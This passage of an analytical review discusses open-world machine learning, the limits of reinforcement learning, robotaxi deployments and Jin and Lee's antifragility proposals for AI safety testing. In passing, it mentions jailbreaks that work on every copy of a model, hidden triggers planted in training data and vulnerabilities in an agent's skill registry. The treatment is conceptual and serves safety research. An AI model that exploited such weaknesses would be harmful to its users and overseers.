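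Most of these remedies are therefore open to the same criticism, that the experimenter must still anticipate how the world can vary. The criticism also applies to GroupDRO, which needs named groups, and PAIRED, which needs a level generator.

Open-world recognition is an exception, since nobody has to list the new classes in advance. Lehman and colleagues object instead that it detects the unknown without addressing how to respond. This is too harsh, because *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes the goal of the wider field as both rejecting the unknown and learning from it. But a self-driving car still has to respond to a new kind of obstacle before it has learned to recognize it.

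Adaptive conformal inference, which their review doesn't cover, seems to be only a partial counterexample to this argument. It predicts sets of answers, and its guarantee about how often those sets contain the right answer holds for any sequence of data, provided that all the possible answers were listed in advance. If a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox, even the set "cat or dog" doesn't contain the right answer. The proof assumes that the full set of listed answers always contains the right one, so the guarantee fails when new classes appear.

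### Time in reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is "time-blind". Its standard formal problem, the Markov decision process, fixes the probabilities of the next state and reward for each action, so the agent trains and works in the same unchanging environment.

The usual objective also discounts later rewards. An agent maximises the expected value of

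G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ...

where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A disaster that costs 10,000 points then counts as a loss of only 0.43 points now, so the agent would accept it in exchange for an immediate gain of half a point. If the agent acts once a second, the disaster is less than 17 minutes away.

Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the weight to 0.90 but slows learning, because the agent has to work out which of many actions caused the result. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising average reward instead. Their theory usually assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, but it cannot recover from eating a deadly mushroom.

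The discount factor seems a weaker part of the case than the frozen environment, because it reduces the weight of all distant consequences, including ones the designers foresaw. An agent that didn't discount would be just as unprepared for a new mushroom.

Most algorithms also divide experience into separate episodes. Suppose a robot can finish a job one second sooner by straining its motor, which uses up 0.1% of the motor's life. If training resets the robot after every job, it doesn't penalize this wear. In use, the robot would save less than 17 minutes over 1,000 jobs and destroy its motor. The designers could add a penalty for wear, but only if they anticipated the problem.

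Training also usually scores one copy of a policy at a time, although a company may deploy hundreds. If each of 800 robotaxis fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, about eight fail on a typical day. If the failures all have the same cause, all 800 cars fail together on about one day in a hundred. The expected reward is the same in both cases. Eleven months before the blackout stopped Waymo's cars, Lehman and colleagues gave the example of a fleet encountering rare weather.

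Finally, many algorithms learn from random mixtures of old and new experience without dates. Suppose a robot has crossed a junction 100 times, and the right of way changed after the first 90. Ninety of its records support the old rule, and the algorithm needs dates to detect that the other ten are newer and that the rule has changed. This problem does concern unforeseen change, and dating the records is a fairly simple remedy.

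### Two strategies for an open world

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Researchers collect varied problems, add any others they can foresee, train a single policy until it stops improving, and deploy it. The alternative is diversify-and-filter, which they see in evolution, science and markets. Many different solutions exist at once, some fail when new problems arise, and new variants continually replace them. In evolution, organisms also create new problems for one another, and mutations can change almost anything about an organism, including how it learns.

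Filtering can leave mostly sturdy variants even when nobody predicts the shocks or knows which variants are sturdy. Suppose 1,000 variants face ten shocks. One hundred are sturdy and have a 90% chance of surviving each shock, while the other 900 are fragile and have a 50% chance. The expected survivors are about 35 sturdy variants and one fragile variant.

But filtering helps only if whatever protected a variant from past shocks also protects it from the next. If each shock instead eliminated a random half of the variants, about one would survive all ten, and its chance of surviving the next would still be one half. Diversify-and-filter therefore relies on an assumption about how past and future changes are related, instead of a list of foreseen changes. That assumption is weaker but can still be wrong. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million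 years before they died out.

The strategy is also wasteful, since about 964 of the 1,000 variants fail. A hospital can't choose among a thousand sepsis alarms by using them all on patients and seeing who survives, but it can run several in the background without showing doctors the results, as researchers did with Epic's model at four health systems. This is a safe way to screen out models that predict poorly, but it can't fully test a system whose actions change what happens next.

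Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions to ordinary problems and discarding those that fail in unusual tests. They also suggest training competing language models on text in the order people wrote it. The TiC-LM experiment has since trained language models on web text in date order, but its purpose was to compare ways of updating the models rather than to filter a diverse population of them.

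### Whether one can always assign probabilities

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, can explain the mushroom example without the distinction. Suppose a meal is worth 1, death −1,000 and walking away 0. Eating the mushroom is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is deadly is below 1 in 1,001. Anyone who knows that some mushrooms kill will put the chance higher than that for an unfamiliar one, and so won't eat it. On this view, the network's mistake was overconfidence.

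Lehman and colleagues answer that a Bayesian needs a list of hypotheses before assigning probabilities to them. A caveman couldn't estimate when people would invent the graphics processor, because he had no concept of a computer. A neural network will always output a number, but there is no theoretical reason to trust that number far from the training data. A Bayesian could reserve 5% for "something I haven't thought of" so that the probabilities add up to 100%, but the 5% wouldn't indicate what to look for or how to prepare.

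Sceptics about probability add that some policies are more robust than others even when nobody can state the odds. Spare fuel helps an aeroplane in many emergencies, including ones nobody listed in advance. Friedman could reply that carrying it implies a belief that some emergency is fairly likely. The two sides would then agree about carrying the fuel and disagree mainly about how to describe the decision. For machine learning, it matters whether anyone can get good probabilities for new situations, and the sceptics have the better case on that question.

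Some machine learning researchers take a middle position. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes growing interest in imprecise probabilities, which can express ignorance with, for example, a range instead of a single number. If the chance that the mushroom is deadly is between 0 and 20%, a cautious agent can assume 20% and not eat it. A range still has to be assigned to a named event, so it can cover possibilities whose probability can't be measured, but not ones that nobody has thought of.

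Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, try to model possibilities that nobody has thought of. Their agent begins with values for only some of the states in its environment. When an action leads to an unknown state, the agent adds that state, gives it the average value of the known ones and then learns from experience. They prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode approaches zero.

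This challenges the view that nobody can formalise unknown unknowns, but the proof relies on convenient conditions. The environment has finitely many states, so the surprises eventually run out, and its rules never change. With high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. The agent also returns to its starting point after every episode, even if the last one ended badly.

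For example, suppose a good meal is worth 1, walking away 0.8 and death 0. If nine of the ten kinds of mushroom the agent knows are edible, eating has an average value of 0.9, so the agent eats the new kind. This exploration is sensible only if the agent comes back to life after dying.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the games that Samothrakis and colleagues proposed, in which even the set of available actions can change midway.

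### Evolution as evidence

Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. Lehman and colleagues present this as success far outside the conditions in which the species evolved. But people notice invasive species because they succeeded. Ecology's rough "tens rule" holds that about one in ten species introduced to the wild in a new region establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. By this rule, the zebra mussel is among the most successful 1% of introduced species. Actual rates vary widely, and birds and mammals have often done much better than one in ten.

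Species introductions aren't a random test of robustness either. The Great Lakes are temperate fresh water, like many of the European lakes and rivers where the mussels already lived. Lehman and colleagues claim only that introduced species can succeed, which one example is enough to show. To show that organisms are more robust than machine learning systems, they would need success rates for both under changes of similar size.

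Comparisons with biology are also older than their paper. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk, Dietterich (2017) listed diverse populations among the lessons of evolution and called them a "portfolio" strategy. He recommended that AI systems use a portfolio of models to cope with phenomena that any single model may omit. At least some researchers had therefore seen the problem, although Dietterich ended by asking for many more ideas.

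In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept and extend the thesis. They describe adaptation as combining optimisation, which improves solutions to known problems, with an open-ended search for novelty, which can solve problems nobody has posed. They add that an animal's needs often work as limits rather than quantities to maximise.

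Suppose foraging brings ten units of food with a 4% risk of death, hiding brings no food and no risk, and an animal can accept an average risk of 2%. Its best policy is to forage half the time, at random. An agent that maximises a single reward always has a best policy without randomness, so no single reward can fully represent this goal.

However, Hamidi and Deacon deny that evolution alone explains what an agent is. Evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, and they turn to thermodynamics to explain how such things could arise. They dispute how much evolution explains but agree that machine learning has a blind spot. Their paper is also conceptual, so it supports the thesis without testing it. They mention recent self-modifying AI agents that keep an archive of variants, in which weaker versions sometimes lead to later breakthroughs, so part of diversify-and-filter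 is already in use.

### Driving systems in a new country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues found it hard to imagine that a driving policy trained only on American data could work in the UK without further training. Waymo (2025) has since announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026, but it trained its software further for the city. Local drivers first covered tens of thousands of miles on London's roads, and the company trained the software in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). The cars began driving themselves in April 2026, with specialists behind the wheel.

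This preparation fits the prediction, but it was small compared with the 170 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded in the United States, and much of what the system had learned there presumably carried over. The comparison with people is also less one-sided than it looks, because an American who rents a car in London already knows to drive on the left and has a lifetime's experience of guessing what other people are about to do.

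Waymo had hoped to open its London service by September 2026 but will probably do so in 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. It still lacks a permit and operating guidelines, so the delay is not evidence that the software failed to adapt.

Uber opened a London robotaxi service in September 2026 using software from Wayve. Wayve is a British company, so the service doesn't test how well its software handles a move to a foreign country. According to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, the service has 15 cars and uses no detailed local maps. The article also relays an error in which a car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. The cars' licences require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first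 robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*), so the driver's presence doesn't show how often the software needs help.

Software from the Chinese company Pony.ai has been in service in Zagreb since August 2026, and UA.News' *Uber and Pony.ai plan to launch robotaxis in London* reports that tests in London will follow. The move to Zagreb took the software to a new country, although people drive on the right in both China and Croatia. Judging how well the system transferred would also require knowing how much local driving it had trained on.

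LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California, and six days later the state banned its cars from freeways. Construction zones are foreseeable, and Waymo had already identified this failure. The incident shows that foreseeing a problem doesn't guarantee a solution, and the distinction between risk and uncertainty doesn't capture this difficulty.

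### The reply from scale

A defender of scale can argue that how a system was trained doesn't settle what it can do. People can drive, even though driving played no part in the natural selection of their ancestors. Similarly, a language model may train on a fixed collection of text, but predicting text that varied could require general methods of reasoning. If the model learns these, it can use them in situations that the training objective didn't cover.

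The mushroom example supports this reply. A network trained only on the size and thickness of caps has no basis for caution about a new kind of mushroom. A language model has been trained on many warnings against eating mushrooms that one can't identify, so an unfamiliar mushroom is a type of problem it has seen before. As training data become broader, more new events will be examples of known types. Lehman and colleagues partly concede this, and note that the training data probably include Knight's work and will include their own paper.

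Models can also adapt through in-context learning, using information in the prompt or conversation without changing their weights. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that deployed models already use this form of meta-learning. They also cited the ARC puzzles, which language models had failed until shortly before the paper was written, as tasks with little support in the training data. The best score on the interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, then rose from below 1% to 62.7% within six months. Critics who relied on the earlier failures should give this improvement considerable weight.

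Lehman and colleagues do have an answer. They said from the start that the failures of current models would keep changing. They also argued that a model can reason well while ignoring what it doesn't know, so reasoning alone isn't enough. CLIP also lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained almost no drawings, which suggests that training data coverage explains much of what looks like generalisation.

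The argument is hard to test because either side can explain almost any result. Critics can say a model succeeded because its training data covered the situation, and defenders can say it failed because it needs more scale. A fair test would have to define in advance what counts as new. Researchers could follow one system through many events and rules that arose after its training data ended.

Even if a model passed such a test, all its copies would share its remaining weaknesses. For example, one jailbreak can work on every copy of a widely used model. Scaling up a single model may make such failures rarer, but it does not provide the diversity that lets some variants survive when others fail.

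## The argument that robustness must grow after deployment

People can keep testing and repairing a system after its release, even if nobody can foresee every change. Jin and Lee argue that this testing and repair should make the system harder to break over time, a property they call antifragility. They make a good case against treating one test as lasting proof of safety. But their mathematics doesn't show that catastrophes are inevitable, and many ordinary learning algorithms would meet their definition of antifragility.

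### Objections to one-time tests

Jin and Lee have three objections to certifying a system once, before deployment. One is the familiar point that environments keep changing after certification. For instance, new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update to a language model's safeguards.

Developers can also be wrong about an environment that doesn't change. If they believe a particular disaster is impossible, they won't test for it. Passing the tests they do run may then make matters worse, because it gives them confidence about dangers those tests never covered.

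Finally, Jin and Lee claim that a system can lose its ability to handle new situations if it never meets any. However, a model with fixed weights keeps whatever abilities it had, although it may need different ones as the world changes. A model that keeps training can lose abilities, but variety doesn't reliably prevent this. In the plasticity experiments, the simulated walking robot got worse whether the floor's friction changed or stayed constant.

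### Robust, resilient and antifragile

The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that benefit from shocks, as muscles do from exercise. Suppose a fraud detector catches 95% of fraudulent payments until criminals invent a new trick. A robust detector would still catch 95%. A resilient one might drop to 70% and then recover to 95%. An antifragile one would end up above 95%, perhaps because learning the new trick also helped it recognise related ones. Jin and Lee want to add antifragility to robustness and resilience, not replace them, and they accept that robustness may be enough where conditions are stable.

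In an appendix, they argue that existing methods fall short. Robust optimisation, including distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), prepares for the worst case within a set of disturbances chosen in advance, whereas an antifragile system would extend that set whenever something outside it happened. Online learning treats shocks as losses to limit. Out-of-distribution (OOD) adaptation and continual learning try to maintain performance as conditions change, but don't seek out rare and dangerous cases. Adversarial training does use failures to improve a model, by training it on inputs designed to make it fail, but this usually happens in separate rounds between versions, so developers end up patching one weakness after another. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is limited by how fast those people work.

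The point about DRO is right. The point about online learning concerns how designers view shocks more than what the system does, since an online learner updates its parameters in the same way whether its designers call a shock a loss or a vaccination. A system would work differently if it sought out shocks, or if its response to one failure also prevented others.

### The cost of a mistaken model

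Let M be the real environment and M† the developers' model of it, both described as Markov decision processes. V_M(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π in the real environment. If π* is the best policy there and π† is the one that looks best in the developers' model, the robustness gap is

Δ = V_M(π*) − V_M(π†)

Suppose a delivery company can send its trucks by a valley road or a mountain road. The valley road's true value is 90 points a day, and the company's model estimates 88. The model estimates 95 for the mountain road because it gives landslides a probability of zero. A landslide actually happens on one day in 1,000 and loses the company 35,000 points, an average of 35 points a day, so the mountain road's true value is only 95 − 35 = 60. The company chooses the mountain road, and the gap between the two true values is 90 − 60 = 30 points a day.

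Jin and Lee derive a lower bound on the gap from three quantities:

- The model misjudges the chosen policy by at least c, which is 95 − 60 = 35 here.
- It misjudges the best policy by at most ε, which is 90 − 88 = 2.
- It prefers the chosen policy to the best one by at most δ, which is 95 − 88 = 7.

If c is greater than δ + ε, then

Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε)

which gives 35 − (7 + 2) = 26. The true gap is 30 because the model undervalued the valley road by 2, whereas the bound allows for the possibility that it overvalued the road by 2.

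The company can't calculate c, because this requires knowing how often landslides really happen and what they cost. Experience may not help for some time, either. There is a 69% chance that the first year passes without a landslide, in which case the company's records will seem to confirm its model.

The bound also stops applying once the company corrects its mistake, because giving landslides their true probability and cost reduces c to about zero. Jin and Lee themselves recommend this kind of correction, so the result is better read as a reason to revise models than as proof that the gap is permanent.

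### Whether catastrophes are inevitable

Jin and Lee nevertheless call catastrophic failures, or "black swans", inevitable in complex AI systems. They base this on theorems in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which concerns disasters caused by misperception in an unchanging world. Its leading example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. According to the paper, the American government's measure of how much loss the bank could endure stayed the same during those hours, and only investors' perception changed.

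One of their theorems is that, in decisions with three states and two steps, a person who misperceives the probabilities will choose a policy other than the best one for some probabilities and rewards. They illustrate misperception with a 1% risk of losing 1,000, which one can insure against for 15. The expected loss is 10, so going without insurance is better on average. Someone who treats the 1% as 2% expects to lose 20 and buys the insurance. This mistake costs only 5 on average.

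Jin and Lee's much stronger version states that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct misperceptions that make the chosen policy catastrophically bad. This can't be true of every such environment, because in a game where the worst outcome is losing one point, no misperception can cause a catastrophe. Even where the claim is true, it shows only that a damaging misperception is possible, not that every system has one.

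A companion theorem rules out black swans if there are only two states or one step. The two-state part also seems too strong. Suppose a robot is either working or broken. Driving fast earns it 1 point but has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown, which loses 1,000 points at the next step. Driving slowly earns nothing and is safe. Driving fast then loses about 9 points on average, but it looks better than driving slowly to anyone who ignores the breakdowns. This correction strengthens Jin and Lee's argument, because dangerous mistakes are possible in even simpler environments than they claim.

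Jin and Lee also argue that the gap is permanent because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extreme harm, so at least some of them must be wrong. But the people who are wrong may not be the ones running the system, and people with different beliefs can still choose the same policy.

The history of attacks on machine learning is better evidence. Researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that altered physical objects could, and then that an attacker could hide a trigger in the training data. According to Jin and Lee, the field considered each attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. This makes further surprises likely where attackers are active, though it is weaker evidence about fields without them.

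Another argument is that risk accumulates over time. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Jin and Lee use this reasoning to argue against accepting a fixed level of risk in return for simpler certification. The reasoning is sound if the risk stays the same, but people can reduce a risk once they know about it. Lee and colleagues likewise conclude that people should correct their perception more often when the events they misjudge are more frequent.

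### Average regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee describe adaptation as two loops. In the fast loop, developers improve a policy N times within their current model. In the slow loop, they revise the model when evidence contradicts it. The delivery company might find better timetables for the mountain road in the fast loop, but it could add landslides to the model only in the slow loop.

Let π_{t,i} be the policy at iteration i of the fast loop after the model's update t, and let π̃_t be the best policy in a comparison environment, M̃_t. The average gap for that version of the model is

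Δ_t = (1/N) Σ_i [V_M̃t(π̃_t) − V_M̃t(π_{t,i})]

and the average dynamic regret over T updates is

R(T) = (1/T) Σ_t Δ_t

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. They think R(T) seldom stays level for long, because threats accumulate unless somebody acts.

An average can keep falling while the system gets worse:

| Model update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
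|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average so far | 20 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The gap grows fivefold between the second and sixth updates, but the system still counts as antifragile because its first version performed so poorly.

The definition also includes many established methods. For example, suppose an ordinary online learner in an unchanging environment has a total regret of √T after T steps. Its average regret falls from 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.01 after 10,000, so it qualifies without any shocks. A perfect system doesn't qualify, because its regret is always zero and can't fall. Since the definition doesn't mention volatility, it can't distinguish between systems that gain from shocks and systems that merely learn.

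Jin and Lee allow regret to be measured against either the real environment or the best model that the community could feasibly build. Calculating regret against the real environment requires knowing it fully. If the comparison is the best feasible model, events that nobody could have thought of add nothing to the regret, even though they are the main reason for wanting antifragility.

### A stricter definition

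An earlier definition does exclude the usual methods. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) considers systems for which the best choice may change every K steps for as long as they run, so the total change V grows in proportion to time. It calls a system antifragile of order K if its dynamic regret is still sublinear in time and equals h(V), where h is a strictly concave function. If h(V) = √V, for example, the regret is 10 when the total change is 100, and 100 when the total change is 10,000. Jin points out that the standard bounds on dynamic regret don't meet this condition, because they grow in proportion to time when V does.

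Even this definition doesn't require a system to benefit from disorder. Once a concave function starts to decrease, it keeps decreasing at least as fast and eventually becomes negative. Regret of the form h(V) can't be negative here, so if V has no upper limit, h can never decrease. The system's total regret is therefore at least as high in a more volatile world, though its regret per unit of change is lower.

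Besbes and colleagues' lower bounds rule out sublinear regret if the change can be arbitrary. Jin replies that these bounds rely on unpredictable changes, whereas real changes often have some structure. For example, a shop's demand might switch between weekday, weekend and holiday patterns. A learner that can recognise these patterns needs to learn each only once, however often they alternate. But Jin acknowledges that such methods fall short when new conditions keep appearing, and that assuming smooth or predictable change could exclude the surprises that antifragility is meant to handle.

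Jin and Lee's broader definition includes ordinary learners, while Jin's stricter one can be met only if change is predictable enough. Jin and Lee accept that the lower bounds rule out full success in adversarial or very changeable conditions. Their practical goal is to shrink the gap rather than eliminate rare failures, and they say that how to design methods that do this is an open problem. Feedback about catastrophes is scarce, and attackers may adapt faster than developers can revise their models.

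### Whether frequent updates are enough

Jin and Lee argue that the regular updates many developers already make may not be sufficient, because they are reactive. Developers make each update as though threats will then stay fixed, but new weaknesses may appear faster than developers can repair the old ones.

Suppose attackers find a new weakness every ten days and each repair takes 30 days. On average, three weaknesses are open to attack at any time. If testers found and repaired half of the weaknesses before attackers found them, the average would fall to 1.5, but cutting the repair time to 15 days would have the same effect. The reply therefore shows only that slow updates are inadequate, not that frequent updates can't work.

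Jin and Lee's better point is that the response to one failure should prevent related failures, so that new weaknesses appear less often. In the example, a new weakness would appear every 20 days, then every 40. Developers could measure this rate directly, though they would have to account for how hard people were looking for weaknesses.

### Certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues make a related argument about open-ended systems that keep producing new artifacts. Let h(A) be the harm from an artifact A, and let M_t now stand for what observers have learned by time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is

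R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

and it is acceptable if it is no greater than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails over time if

∃ t < t′ < t*: R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

An artifact produced at time t′ is acceptably safe, but one produced later, at time t*, is not. Suppose a system designs industrial chemicals and the threshold for acceptable risk is 0.01. If observers estimate a risk of 0.002 for next month's designs and 0.03 for next year's, they can approve the system for a month but not for a year.

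Both estimates in this condition are made at time t, so the observers can already foresee the later problem. It would be more dangerous if they estimated a risk of 0.005 for next year's designs and discovered a year later that it was 0.2. To cover that case, the condition would have to compare the estimate made at time t with one made after the observers had learned more.

Novelty alone doesn't imply harm. A system that composed ever more surprising melodies could satisfy the definition of open-endedness forever without exceeding the threshold. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a parallel condition for alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a measure of human values. They accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for science or robotics, where failures can do more damage.

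Their data on OpenClaw, the email agent, suggest that a test can quickly go out of date. The agent reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to over 5,400 skills that users could add, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. A certificate for the agent as first released would not have covered skills that people wrote afterwards.

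### What developers would do differently

Jin and Lee's checklist includes "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign. They recommend repeating stress tests at set intervals, inviting outsiders to attack the system, and watching for drift after deployment. Developers should add each failure and near miss to their model of possible threats. In the delivery example, the company could use a few small rockfalls to anticipate landslides. Jin and Lee also suggest a shared list of AI failures, like the public list of known vulnerabilities in computer security.

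Benchmarks would change as well. Jin and Lee want them to incorporate new attacks, and Sheth and colleagues want them to become harder as a system gains abilities. They also want testers to attack the whole process by which an open-ended system develops, rather than one version of the system. But changing a benchmark makes scores harder to compare. If a model's score falls from 80% to 70% after the benchmark gains new attacks, the model may be no weaker than before. Testers could deal with this by reporting scores on the old and new questions separately.

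When a test has to involve real users, Jin and Lee recommend a staged rollout, which starts with a small group or with uses where failure matters less. This limits the damage from a failure but also the chance of finding one. If one use in 10,000 causes a serious failure, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 uses. If conditions change during the trial, the earlier uses become weaker evidence.

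### The risks of learning from live failures

Deliberately stressing a live system can cause the harm that developers want to prevent. Jin notes that it is hard to know how much stress is safe, and that too little may be uninformative. In a power grid or a hospital, a failure in one part can spread to others, and regulations may forbid such tests.

In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses points for breaking a vase. Its goal is correct, but it may still have to break a vase to learn that it shouldn't. Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe seems to require an accurate model that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or an overseer who blocks unsafe actions. All three depend on people already knowing a good deal about the dangers, which they don't when an event is unforeseen.

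Simulations avoid harm to real people, which is why Jin and Lee recommend them. But a simulation contains only the dangers its builders included, although these may combine in ways the builders didn't expect. It can also be expensive to build, which puts smaller laboratories at a disadvantage.

Sharing failures also has risks, because incident records may contain private data and publishing a weakness can help attackers before anyone has repaired it. Jin and Lee favour the usual practice in computer security, where researchers tell the affected developers privately and give them a short time to fix the problem before publishing.

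### Trials that have measured a benefit

Jin and Lee's argument is conceptual, so evidence that antifragile methods work has to come from elsewhere. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024) tested a reinforcement learning system on simulated city traffic for 50 episodes under normal conditions, then for 25 more with steadily growing disruption to demand. The system's performance gain averaged 10.7% and reached 27.6% in the final episode. Model predictive control, a standard method that plans ahead using a model of the traffic, gained 13.0% at the peak of the disruption.

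This is a good result for the controller, but a growing percentage gain doesn't prove that it benefited from disruption. The comparison method may have got worse faster. If the average delay rises from 100 to 200 seconds under the comparison method and from 90 to 145 seconds under the controller, the gain grows from 10% to 27.5%, even though drivers wait longer than before under both. The experimenters also chose the kind of disruption, and it increased gradually.

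*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) found no such benefit in systems made up of several language model agents. Stress lowered the average quality of their work, as rated by a judge, in every arrangement tested, and the paper concludes that these systems are not yet antifragile in the strong sense. However, the effects of stress varied more than expected, and the paper suggests that a future learning mechanism could exploit this variation.

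Some research uses the label loosely. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies it to a drone controller that switches between a fixed set of policies, each trained against attacks of a different strength. The paper offers a proof that the controller's expected reward improves over time under an unfamiliar attack, provided the attack's strength changes slowly or stays constant for a while. If the reward fell from 80 to 40 when the attack began and then climbed to 65, that would count as improvement under attack, but by Jin and Lee's distinction it would be at most partial resilience.

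A more direct test, similar to a vaccine trial, would expose one of two copies of a system to controlled shocks and then subject both to the same new kind of shock. If the exposed copy did better, it would have benefited from the earlier shocks. Jin adds that a single run isn't enough and that researchers should vary the level of stress across many settings. To measure the outcome, they could follow Lehman's 2019 proposal to let the environment drift and count the catastrophic failures under each method. The count should include failures during the controlled shocks, since otherwise a method whose failures happened early could look safe.
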